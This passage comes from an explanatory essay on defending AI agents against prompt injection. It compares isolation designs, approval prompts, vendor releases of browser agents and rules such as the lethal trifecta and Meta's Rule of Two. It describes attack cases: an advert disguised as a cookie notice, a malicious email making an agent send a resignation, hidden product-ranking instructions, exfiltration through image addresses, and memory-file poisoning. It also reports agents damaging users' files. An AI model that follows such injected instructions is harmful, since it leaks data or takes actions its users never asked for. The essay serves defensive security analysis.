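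The choice of policy can matter as much as the decision to have one. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two policies on the same agent, which ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. With only AgentDojo's built-in defence, the agent completed 83.7 per cent of tasks when not under attack. Adding a policy based on where data came from reduced this to 62.5 per cent, and adding FIDES's stricter policy reduced it to 33.2 per cent. Both policies kept the attack success rate below 1 per cent, so the stricter one lowered task completion by nearly 30 percentage points more with little measured gain in security. However, the test used one standard attack, and an adaptive attacker might expose a difference in security between the two policies.

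Kolluri and colleagues object to how researchers usually compare defended and undefended agents. Researchers count a task as failed if the defence blocks a necessary action, but they let the undefended agent take any action. Companies rarely release agents with that much freedom. GitHub's Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, can read files on its own in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor but needs the user's approval for other tool calls. A fairer test would count how many tasks each agent completes with a given number of approvals.

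By that measure, the secure designs do better. Even a basic form of information-flow control cut the number of approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed, because the software could approve many actions by itself. Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, an agent that takes the policies into account when planning. It cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 and completed up to 9 per cent more tasks than FIDES when neither could ask for help. A restricted agent may therefore save work compared with one that constantly interrupts its user.

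### Browsers, desktops and the command line

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. A policy can refer to an email tool by name, but a click may log the agent in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the pointer. The agent must also read the screen to decide what to do next, and the screen may show adverts and strangers' comments.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose planning model never sees the screen. The planning model writes one long program in advance, with branches for the situations that might arise, and a quarantined model looks at the screen to determine which branch applies. The programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 tasks. The system completed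 57 per cent of those with five attempts at each, and 28 per cent with one.

An attacker can also steer such an agent between branches already in the program. Foerster and colleagues hid a fake cookie notice inside an advert. Because the program included a routine step for dismissing cookie notices, the agent clicked the advert and went to the attacker's site. The researchers tried comparing the screen image with the page's underlying code and getting a second opinion from another model, but neither check reliably stopped these attacks.

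Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, recovered most of the lost usefulness by planning one action at a time. Suppose a shop owner asks the agent to copy a customer's review into a product's description field. The software covers the review with a labelled blank before the planning model sees the page. The model writes a short program to type the contents of that blank into the description field. Another model locates the field on the covered page, so a misleading advert cannot redirect the click. The software inserts the review only after these steps. If the review contains an order to change the product's title, the agent types out the order as part of the text.

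Secure-CUA completed an average of 53.6 per cent of 400 web tasks, compared with 55.1 per cent for an unprotected agent and 13.2 per cent for the design by Foerster and colleagues. It took about three times as long as the unprotected agent. Some losses were larger than the average, up to 13.4 percentage points with Claude Opus 5, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did better with the protection.

These figures come from ordinary tasks without an attacker. The security claim rests on a mathematical proof, which assumes that the software correctly labels everything an attacker could control. Choudhary and colleagues wrote the labelling rules by hand for four websites. Secure-CUA weakens Willison's prediction that safe browser agents would be impossible, but only for sites whose pages developers have labelled in advance. A general-purpose browser agent would need reliable labels for any page it might open.

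Programming agents raise a similar problem on the command line, where one short command can do almost anything. Claude Code offers a sandbox, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. *Flowsh* (2026) presents a more flexible command line for agents, which labels files and tracks what each command reads and changes. In tests that assumed a perfect human approver, it needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than a looser sandbox on office-type tasks, and 22.5 times fewer on a benchmark of command-line tasks. With no approvals, no attack in its tests succeeded.

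### Asking the user first

When a policy does not automatically allow an action, most of these systems require the user to approve or reject it. The software reliably waits for an answer, but this protects the user only if they actually consider the action before answering.

Human approval is already common in commercial agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back to a person, who may change its details before it runs.

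Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" to everything as fast as possible. Engineers now call this approval fatigue, and there is good evidence for it. Anthropic found in 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. The company's paid testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

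Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with auto mode, and the testers were not risking their own files. Even so, fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, because the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands while still fresh.

An approval prompt may not give users the information they need to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effects. For example, a user who approves the routine-looking command `python3 setup.py` approves anything the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that a harmless-looking step can complete a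 harmful sequence, so the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself.

People also approach an agent's questions in the wrong frame of mind. Many have learned to be suspicious of unexpected emails, but someone who has delegated a job mainly wants it finished. According to *Are You Sure?* (2026), the user starts asking whether the job is done instead of whether it is safe.

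*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people without a software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. No attacker was involved. People who judged every action separately let through about 40 per cent of the unrequested ones. A group that first set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information let through about 60 per cent. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then usually said yes when the agent asked.

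Human approval is therefore a poor main defence. It may work better as an occasional one, which is the best argument for designs that approve routine actions automatically. *SPIDES* (2026), a system for browser agents, needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. But that evaluation assumes an ideal user who always tells safe requests from unsafe ones. If real users perform like Anthropic's testers, many attacks could get through even with only two approval requests per task. A developer who wants a guarantee should block irreversible actions outright.

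Developers might also ask users to approve whole plans instead of individual actions. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. They probably rejected some plans for being poor rather than dangerous, but people still seem to read them. Foerster and colleagues point out that users can inspect an agent's whole program before it runs. Users could inspect CaMeL's programs too, at least if they can read them or have a clear translation.

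### Useful instructions, mistakes and persuasion

A design that isolates outside text also blocks any useful instructions that text contains. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that agents are valuable partly because they can act on what they discover, such as instructions on a web page for using an unfamiliar service. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) likewise objects that CaMeL's fixed plan may prevent an agent from completing tasks when its environment changes.

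One reply is to let the user endorse text as trustworthy. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, a harmless email contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. Without an endorsement, the user has to approve all ten actions separately. Prudentia can instead ask the user to endorse the email once and then carry out all ten. This saves effort but makes a mistake more harmful. Injected text can be invisible, so a user who endorses an email may also be endorsing an attacker's instructions.

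Planning one step at a time, as Secure-CUA does, also helps an agent adapt. Foerster and colleagues found that many computer tasks depend less on live information than they appear to, because a good planner can predict most of what the agent will encounter.

Strict design limits would defeat the purpose of some products. The OpenClaw owner whose assistant bought a car needed an agent that could respond to whatever the dealers wrote. If the assistant had to follow a fixed program, a dealer's email could not make it search the owner's files, but it could still influence the next offer. A developer could cap the price in ordinary code and require the owner to approve the purchase. But a developer who insisted on a guarantee against prompt injection would have to turn down customers who wanted the assistant to settle the deal alone.

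Complexity is another difficulty. Willison worried in 2023 that developers adding features to a dual-model assistant would accidentally let untrusted text reach the privileged model, which would undo all the protection. CaMeL adds policies that someone has to write correctly. Willison said he still struggled with the permission system of Amazon's cloud service after two decades in application security, and that asking ordinary users to write such policies made him "deeply nervous".

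Beurer-Kellner and colleagues answer that developers should keep the designs simple and build for one application at a time. A developer whose assistant only books hotels can write a short policy once, and users never have to see it. Willison hoped that well-chosen defaults and a clear interface would make CaMeL practical. Neither answer helps much with a general-purpose assistant, because its developer cannot predict which combinations of data and actions users will want.

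Finally, an attacker can trick the user into leaking data. Willison imagined a hidden instruction that makes the quarantined model encode everything in its prompt as a string of seemingly meaningless characters, then tell the user to paste the string into a certain website to get a funny picture of a monkey. Limits on tools can't stop this attack, because the user sends the data.

Willison suggested using another model to warn users about such requests. He normally distrusts AI filters, but a false alarm here takes only a moment of the user's attention, so developers can make the filter very cautious. They can also limit what an attacker could steal by giving the quarantined model one stranger's email at a time, with no private data, so that a user who was tricked would only send the attacker's own message back.

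## The case for releasing and managing the remaining risk

Between August and December 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released or previewed an agent that operates web pages in the user's browser, and each admitted that attackers might still hijack it through prompt injection. They argue that people already live with imperfect security in email and ordinary software. A company can release an agent in stages, restrict its most dangerous uses, watch for attacks and repair weaknesses as they appear. Security engineers call the risk that remains after these measures residual risk. The dispute is over whether that risk is small enough to accept, and who gets to decide.

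### What the companies released, and on what terms

Anthropic began with a small trial, described in *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025), that let 1,000 subscribers install its Chrome extension. The company wanted testers who did not use their computers for anything safety-critical or sensitive. It blocked financial, adult and pirated-content sites and asked users to confirm risky actions. Anthropic said it had to fix some vulnerabilities before a general release and wanted attack success rates "much closer to zero", but it did not name a figure.

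Every paying customer could use the extension within four months. Anthropic opened it to all Max subscribers on 24 November 2025, citing better defences, and to the remaining paid plans on 18 December. In the November announcement, Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" and said that even a 1 per cent success rate "still represents meaningful risk".

Anthropic announced the formal launch in 2026 in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. By then, almost none of the company's own test attacks succeeded against its newest models with every safeguard on. The agent now acts without asking by default, under the same kind of automatic review as Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic still describes prompt injection as "a moving target".

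According to Anthropic's help page *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, as of late November 2026 the agent may now open financial sites if the user gives permission. Anthropic warns that "the risk is not zero" and strongly advises against using the extension to manage investments, handle contracts, process medical information or deal with sites that contain other people's personal information. But an ordinary inbox is full of other people's personal information, and drafting email replies was one of the uses Anthropic described when it announced the pilot. Customers who followed the advice strictly would have to give up much of the product's intended use.

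OpenAI released Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, to Mac users worldwide on 21 October 2025. Subscribers to three of its paid plans also got a preview of "agent mode", in which ChatGPT clicks and types on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or access other programs on the computer. On certain sensitive sites, such as banks, it would pause to make sure the user was watching. Users could also run it logged out of their accounts. OpenAI warned that "our safeguards will not stop every attack" and told users to weigh the tradeoffs.

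The next day Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". Willison (2025) reviewed Stuckey's statement in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* and tested the feature meant to keep users watching the agent. The agent kept working on GitHub and a bank's site after he switched to another application. This was one person's quick test in launch week, but it shows that an announced safeguard may not yet work in the product.

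In December OpenAI went further, writing in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the problem was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI had trained a model to invent attacks on its own agent. In one attack, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email in the inbox caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI retrained the agent against such attacks and sent the new version to all Atlas users. It also advised them to avoid broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". Atlas would still attempt such requests, which are roughly what Willison's imaginary assistant, Marvin, was meant to handle.

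Atlas lasted less than a year. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the browser would stop working on 9 August, but *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) describes a reshuffle of products rather than a retreat from browsing agents. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directs users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. The app's browser can download files, which the Atlas agent could not do at launch, and 9to5Mac reported that it also manages passwords.

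OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes warning labels for features whose risks the industry has not "fully addressed", and the restricted mode for cautious customers that Willison welcomed. Lockdown Mode, OpenAI's strictest setting, switches off agent mode and live web access altogether, so it has no browser agent. OpenAI says most users do not need it.

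Google was the most explicit about the weakness in its design. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) writes that the model that plans the agent's actions is "inherently vulnerable" because it reads untrusted web pages. Google therefore added a second model, partly inspired by CaMeL and the dual-model pattern. This model sees only a description of each proposed action, not the page, and can veto it. Other safeguards limit the agent to websites relevant to the task and make it ask before visiting banking or medical sites. The agent is also meant to pause before buying or sending messages. Google offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach.

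These measures use ideas from the strict designs but don't provide their guarantee. The planning model still reads the attacker's text and chooses what to do next. Google says it aims to make harm "difficult and costly" for attackers to cause. The first version also had a simpler limit on websites than the full design, because Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks before tuning them.

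By August 2026 Google was promoting the agent, now called auto browse, to businesses. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) suggests that a finance team could have a browser agent log into several billing sites and reconcile the invoices. Chrome still requires a person's approval before the agent submits a payment, finalises a contract or sends a mass email.

When these companies block the agent from certain sites, they are declining, on a small scale, to build something unsafe. But unlike Willison, they are willing to release the agent before anyone can guarantee its safety, and they relax some restrictions as their test results improve.

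### The comparison with ordinary software and with phishing

No software is free of risk. Developers release browsers and operating systems knowing that people will find flaws in them, then fix those flaws as they are found. OpenAI describes its work on Atlas in similar terms, as a "well-worn path" of testing real systems, responding to failures and shipping fixes. Stuckey compared prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s and said that everyone would need to learn responsible use.

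Computer viruses offer only limited reassurance as a precedent. Willison doubted that the average person ever learned to avoid them, and noted that the fight against them has gone much better on phones, which tightly restrict what software can do. If he is right, restricting software helped more than educating users. Prompt injection is also harder to fix permanently than SQL injection, because after a model is retrained against one attack, nobody can be sure it will resist the next variation.

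Anthropic compares prompt injection to phishing, and OpenAI compares it to scams and social engineering. Employees regularly fall for such tricks, but employers still give them email because a company would lose far more without it. If an agent were no easier to fool than a careful employee, it would seem odd to demand perfection only from the agent.

This is a good argument against demanding a mathematical proof before any release. But it leaves out how organisations cope with gullible staff. A sensible employer does not let a junior clerk move the company's savings on the basis of one email, and may require a second signature on large payments. Treating an agent the same way would mean restricting its access, as advocates of strict design limits recommend.

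An attacker who deceives one clerk must also start again with the next, who may be warier or have heard about the trick. Copies of an agent share the same weaknesses, so a text that fools one may fool them all. Willison adds that he would let a trusted friend use his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing it, and an AI system cannot be held accountable in that way.

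### An illustrative calculation

Refusing to build these applications also deprives people of their benefits. Anthropic reported that its own staff had used early versions of the extension to manage calendars, schedule meetings and handle routine expense reports. These are examples from the seller, not measurements, but the extension does save time for whoever would otherwise do the work.

A simple calculation shows how someone might weigh that time against the risk. All the figures are invented. Suppose an assistant reads 10,000 emails a year, one in 1,000 is hostile, 1 per cent of hostile emails succeed, and each success costs $20,000. The expected loss is

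10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × $20,000 = $2,000 a year.

If the owner values an hour at $50, saving 40 hours a year, or less than an hour a week, would offset this risk. Many people would accept that trade-off. If better defences reduced the success rate to 0.1 per cent, the expected loss would fall to $200, and saving four hours a year would offset it.

The share of hostile emails is the least reliable number in the calculation because attackers choose it. If one attacker sent 300 more, at almost no cost, the assistant would receive 310 hostile emails that year instead of 10. At the same success rate and loss per successful attack, the expected loss would rise from $2,000 to $62,000. An estimate based on last year's attacks may also be too low, since criminals have more reason to write injections once millions of people own assistants worth attacking.

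An average also doesn't show whether losses are spread out or come all at once. Suppose 100,000 customers use the same assistant and each faces an expected loss of $2,000 a year, or $200 million in total. If the attacks were independent, about 10,000 would succeed each year, spread fairly evenly, and an insurer could plan for them. If instead all the risk came from a single text that works on every copy and turns up, on average, once in ten years, the average would still be $200 million a year, but it would come as a $2 billion loss about once a decade.

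Shared weaknesses do give the seller one advantage, because a single repair protects every customer. If the company noticed the attack and blocked it after 1 per cent of customers had lost money, the bad year would cost $20 million instead of $2 billion. OpenAI emphasises rapid response, and Willison, who is sceptical of most of its other measures, liked this one "a lot" because the company can look for new attacks across its whole user base. Rapid response doesn't help the first victims, though, and it depends on somebody noticing the attack. An attack that copies a mailbox is much harder to notice than one that sends an unexpected resignation letter.

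The calculation is therefore most useful when losses are small and recoverable. If the mailbox belongs to a lawyer with confidential client files, and the loss is $2 million instead of $20,000, the expected loss rises to $200,000 a year. That is more than any plausible saving in one person's time.

### Learning from use

Another reason to release, according to Anthropic, is that internal testing cannot reproduce what people ask for, which sites they visit and how malicious content appears in practice. A company that waited for perfect laboratory results might never learn about the attacks that matter. Anthropic now adds attacks found through real-world monitoring to the library it trains its models on.

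OpenAI's experience partly undercuts the argument that a company needs the public to discover its product's weaknesses, a need that shrinks as automated testing improves. The company says its automated attacker found strategies that neither its human testers nor outsiders had reported, and it presents this as a way to fix weaknesses before criminals use them. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) described a stronger successor that broke an older model in 84 per cent of test scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human testers.

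Simulations cannot fully replace real use, because a simulated inbox contains only the situations its designers thought of. OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a live vending machine in its own office, run by an AI agent, and GPT-Red cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. That trial exposed a working system to attack with little at stake. A pilot with 1,000 informed volunteers can be defended on similar grounds. Opening an agent to every paying customer in order to learn from them is harder to justify, because each additional user adds exposure and most add little knowledge. Developers also learn only from the attacks their monitoring detects.

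### Competition

Anthropic called browser-using AI "inevitable" when it announced its pilot. It said its safety work was "especially urgent" because other such agents were already emerging. The implied argument is that if careful companies stay out, careless ones will supply the market and set its norms. By entering, Anthropic could develop safeguards and share what it learned with developers who build on its models.

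This argument has some merit. Anthropic published its own failure rates in August 2025, which gave critics such as Willison a figure to criticise. But every company can make the same argument about its competitors, so it would justify almost any release. A company's belief that a product is inevitable also does not make a particular version of it safe. The argument gives a careful company a reason to enter the market only if it stays more careful than its rivals once it has customers to keep.

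### Who accepts the risk

OpenAI says that some users may be comfortable with these risks and that it is important to let them decide. People make comparable choices when they buy a motorcycle or invest their savings. An adult who understands the danger and has only her own data to lose has a strong claim to choose for herself.

Few users are in that position, because the risks are hard to judge and people readily approve whatever an agent asks. Even with better warnings, users' consent would not cover other people, who are exposed to the risk without being warned or saving any time. A hijacked mailbox exposes everyone who has written to its owner, and a hijacked work account exposes the employer's customers.

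The seller is badly placed to decide for others whether the risk is acceptable, because it earns money from the release while much of the loss falls on them. Even a sincere company can be too quick to accept a risk it profits from. OpenAI will remove an "Elevated Risk" label when it determines that the risk is low enough for general use. Anthropic tells customers that they "remain responsible" for everything the agent does on their behalf, including purchases and messages.

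Anthropic is more cautious where the data is most sensitive. The extension is off by default for organisations that have set up their accounts to comply with HIPAA, the US medical privacy law. Even if they turn it on, it isn't covered by the agreement under which Anthropic handles their patient data.

### Buyers who were advised to say no

Customers can refuse to use an application even when its developer releases it. In December 2025 Gartner, a research firm that advises large organisations on technology, published *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. According to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*, Gartner's analysts accepted that the products could transform how people use the web, but wrote that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future".

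Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reports that prompt injection was only one of the analysts' reasons for the pause. They also worried about agents that reason badly, buy the wrong things or give up passwords to phishing sites, and about employees who get the browser to complete their cybersecurity training. They complained that default settings "prioritize user experience over security". Even a perfect defence against injection would leave some of these problems unsolved.

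Many executives already felt the same way. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, published that November, cites the outlet's research finding that 98 per cent of business leaders were unwilling to let agents take actions in their core systems. These are stated attitudes, and attitudes to AI products can change quickly.

Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) called a blanket ban futile because the technology had already spread throughout companies. If employees would ignore a ban, their employer may be safer supplying one restricted agent than pretending that they use none. But a product's popularity is not evidence that it is safe, and an employer that cannot stop every unauthorised use can still refuse to connect an agent to its payroll.

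It is unclear whether Gartner still gave this advice in late 2026. It had recommended the block until organisations could adequately manage the risks, and product changes since then have made that easier in some ways and harder in others. Atlas, one of the browsers that prompted the warning, is no longer available. Administrators can limit Anthropic's extension to a list of approved sites, so a company that wants an agent only for a few internal tools has less need for a total ban. But the extension's default settings have become more permissive, and it now takes most actions without asking unless the user or the company changes them.

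## Where the line falls between chatbots and agents

In May 2023, Harrison Chase asked whether a developer should hold back something as simple as a chatbot if it is left unprotected against prompt injection. That looked like an easy case, unlike the hard cases of browser and email agents.

Willison gave two reasons to worry even about chatbots and did not draw a line between them and agents. First, words alone can hurt people. He mentioned a recent case in Belgium involving a chatbot and a user's self-harm, and thought a web page that took over Bing's chatbot could do similar damage. Second, companies were connecting ChatGPT to their internal documents. Even a chatbot with no tool for sending anything could leak those documents through a link that the user clicked, as with the records in Willison's database plug-in.

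He gave a clearer answer in the RedMonk interview in late 2023, saying that the danger arises when an application combines untrusted text with private data or the power to act. He also described a case that falls between a plain chatbot and an agent. Someone asks a chatbot with web search for the best tent for four people, and one manufacturer has hidden an instruction on its page telling the chatbot to list its tent first. Nothing leaks and the chatbot only answers the question, but the user may buy a worse tent.

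Security engineers have since proposed more exact tests. The three best known are Willison's lethal trifecta, Meta's Agents Rule of Two, and a rule that sets a model's privileges according to who wrote the text it reads.

### The lethal trifecta

Under Willison's test from June 2025, an attacker can steal data through an application only if it combines private data, untrusted content and external communication. The attacker uses the untrusted content to give the model instructions and the external communication to get the data out. A developer who removes any one of the three prevents the theft, however susceptible the model is to prompt injection.

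Willison usually recommends removing external communication, because assistants often exist to work with private data, and untrusted text can arrive by too many routes to block them all. But the ways data can leave are also easy to miss. If a chatbot displays an image from an outside server, the user's browser requests that image automatically, so data hidden in its address leaks without a click. A reply on a support ticket can also leak data if the attacker can read the ticket. Microsoft 365 Copilot loaded images only from approved addresses, but Willison reported that one approved Teams address would forward requests to any other site.

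The trifecta does not cover sabotage. Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, warned that if an agent's tools can do damage without leaking data, exposure to malicious instructions may be enough to cause harm. In March 2026, Andrew Bullen, head of AI security at the payments company Stripe, named this simpler danger the "lethal bifecta". According to *Lethal Bifecta*, a page of notes on his talk, it needs only untrusted content and a sensitive action. Bullen admitted that the word "sensitive" was "very load-bearing". As a rule of thumb, he applied it to changes to live systems, messages and broad announcements. Most of an agent's tool calls are none of these, so a developer can let them run freely.

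### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers theft and sabotage together. It borrows its form from a 2019 guideline for Chromium, the software underlying Google's Chrome browser, which tells programmers to combine no more than two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's version says that, within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

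- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

To "change state" is to alter something, for example by deleting a file or placing an order. If a task needs all three properties and the developer cannot split it into separate sessions, Meta says the agent must not operate autonomously and needs, at a minimum, supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Like Willison's refusal, the rule is provisional, and Meta intends it to apply until researchers can make models reliably detect and refuse injections.

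Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant and finds three ways to comply. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could work in a test environment with no real mailbox, which removes B. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C. An assistant in a test environment can't help anyone with their real inbox, so in practice the developer has two options.

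An agent may also change its properties partway through a session. It could begin by researching the open web without access to anything private, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens the company's internal systems. A hostile instruction from the web may still be in the prompt, but the agent can no longer send anything out. Meta's definition of C also covers changes to those systems, so the developer would have to block those too.

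Memory complicates this reliance on sessions. *ASTELD* (2026) describes how an attacker can get OpenClaw, a popular personal assistant, to alter its own memory files, so that the malicious behaviour survives a restart and carries over into new sessions. A commentary also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) asks whether "change state" includes the agent's internal state. For an agent with memory, either the term must include internal state or the developer must treat anything the agent saved after reading untrusted text as untrusted.

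### Privileges that drop to the author's

David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. The rule requires no counting, and he calls it "attractively simple".

The rule works best in cases like a customer-service bot. If a customer may see her own orders but not other people's, the bot gets exactly that access while it reads her messages. Whatever she writes, she can obtain only information she was already entitled to. The rule can also allow more than a blanket ban on acting after reading someone else's text. For example, a colleague with permission to book a meeting room could ask for one by email, and the assistant could book it.

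To apply the rule, software must know who wrote each piece of text. Attackers can forge a sender's name, and a shared document may have a dozen authors. When a text has several authors, the cautious approach is to allow only the actions that every one of them is permitted to take.

Restricting tools is also not enough if the prompt already contains secrets. Suppose Marvin has read its owner's tax return before a stranger's message arrives. Marvin then loses permission to search the mailbox, but the tax return is still in the prompt. If Marvin can still open web pages, which anybody is allowed to do, it can send the figures out inside a web address. The developer therefore has to process the stranger's message in a fresh prompt or block every way Marvin could send data out.

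### Where the tests disagree

An agent might read customers' complaints and tidy a company's order database, with permission to delete records but no way to send anything outside the company. It passes the trifecta test, because nobody can steal data through it. It fails the Rule of Two, because it reads untrusted complaints, has access to a sensitive system and can change that system. It also fails the privilege-drop rule, because a customer isn't allowed to delete other people's orders. A developer who relied on the trifecta alone would release an agent that could delete orders because of instructions in a complaint.

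Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the Rule of Two for filling this gap but objected to Meta's original diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", including A with C. He argued that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data or systems. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system. An agent without B can therefore change only things that do not matter to its user's security, such as files in a sandbox. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

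Ayzenberg reads a harmful action as always involving both B and C, because the agent must reach something sensitive in order to damage it. If the agent also processes untrusted text, it has all three of Meta's properties, so Meta's test gives the same answer as Bullen's two-property test. This agreement depends on how broadly the developer defines sensitive systems, and Ayzenberg defines them in relation to the user. One of Meta's own examples is a research assistant that has no private data but can fill in forms on any website. An attacker might use it to flood a stranger's site with false submissions. The user would lose nothing, and the assistant would still comply with Meta's rule. Meta lists spam among the threats the rule does not address.

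The tests split differently on the CV screener that David C describes. If it only gives the recruiter a score, it cannot communicate externally and changes nothing, so it passes both the trifecta test and the Rule of Two. But under the privilege-drop rule, a candidate's text should not be able to determine his score, because he is not allowed to score himself. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) argues that an injection causes real harm only if private data reaches an unauthorised destination or untrusted content triggers a capability the agent was not given. The CV screener is a counterexample, because returning a score is its intended function and a false score can still deprive an honest candidate of an interview. Meta classes misinformation in an agent's answer as a "lower consequence" outcome, which is reasonable when someone is choosing a tent but less so when a recruiter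 is choosing whom to interview.

### Eight applications, from a chatbot to a coding agent

The tests usually give the same result for ordinary products. In this table, an application fails the trifecta test if it has all three ingredients, and fails the Rule of Two if it has all three of Meta's properties and runs without supervision.

| Application | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Privilege-drop rule |
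|---|---|---|---|
| Private chatbot with text only and no search, files or memory | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Chatbot with web search | Fails if the model can compose the web addresses it opens | Fails in the same case | Fails in the same case |
| Chatbot that reads outside text and displays outside images or links | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Public customer-service bot | Fails if it can look up any customer's records | Fails in the same case | Passes if it has only the current customer's access |
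| CV screener | Passes if it only returns a score | Passes if a person acts on the score | Fails if the CV can determine its own score |
| Assistant that reads and sends email | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Browser agent logged in to accounts | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Coding agent with credentials and internet access | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The web-search row applies if the conversation contains something private, as many do. With the public bot, the attacker is the customer, who can read the data in the reply and needs no other way to get it out.

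If an application fails a test, its developer also needs to know how bad the consequences would be, including who would suffer and whether anyone could repair the damage. Nobody has graded this exact series of products, so the verdicts below extend what each camp has said about similar ones.

| Application | Who is harmed, and can it be undone? | Safeguard that moves it across the line | Refuse for now | Build within strict limits | Release and manage |
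|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private chatbot | The user, through bad advice; usually, but not if it leads to self-harm | None needed against strangers' text; moderation for harmful answers | Build | Build | Release |
| Chatbot with web search | The user; bad advice usually, a leaked conversation never | Open only addresses that the user typed or a search engine returned | Build with the safeguard | Build with the safeguard | Release and repair gaps |
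| Chatbot with outside images or links | The user and anyone mentioned in the chat; a leak never | Show images and links only from carefully approved sites, or not at all | Refuse without the safeguard | Build with the safeguard | Release with filters |
| Customer-service bot | The company, through embarrassment or a bad refund, usually; other customers, through leaked records, never | Give it the current customer's access and cap refunds in code | Build for general questions; refuse access to all records | Build with the customer's own access | Release and watch for abuse |
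| CV screener | The recruiter and rival candidates; only if somebody notices in time | Assess each CV separately, and have a person check the evidence before deciding | Refuse if the score decides alone | Build with fixed fields and a human decision | Release with spot checks |
| Email assistant | The owner and everyone who has written to them; deletion sometimes, a leak never | Keep strangers' text away from the planning model and limit recipients | Refuse the unrestricted version | Build the restricted version | Release with checks before sending |
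| Logged-in browser agent | The user, their contacts and perhaps an employer; some purchases, but not leaks | Browse logged out, or only on sites with reliably labelled pages | Refuse logged-in use | Build for the labelled sites | Release with site restrictions and automatic review |
| Coding agent | The developer, the employer and its customers; code from backups, but not leaked secrets | Use a sandbox with limited network access and credentials for test accounts | Refuse production credentials | Build in the sandbox | Release with automatic review |

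Some tools add more risk than others. A customer-service bot that only answers general questions is safer than a private assistant that displays images from outside sources, even though any stranger can talk to the bot. DPD, a delivery company, switched its bot off in January 2024 after customers got it to swear, which embarrassed the company but did little other harm.

The first two camps also agree more often than their reputations suggest. Someone who favours refusal has little reason to object to the search chatbot or the sandboxed coding agent once the safeguard is in place. Willison already lets coding agents operate websites through a browser that is not logged in to his accounts. The main dispute is over the last three rows, where the companies release products with access that both other camps would remove.

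It also matters whether the damage can be undone. A developer can restore a deleted database from backups that the agent cannot reach, but backups cannot undo a leak. The page on Bullen's talk suggests letting an agent make some changes immediately if a person can reverse them. That works for a calendar entry but not for an email the recipient has already read. For coding agents, Willison recommends credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits. An attacker who stole them could run up only a small bill.

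### Why "chatbot" is a poor guide

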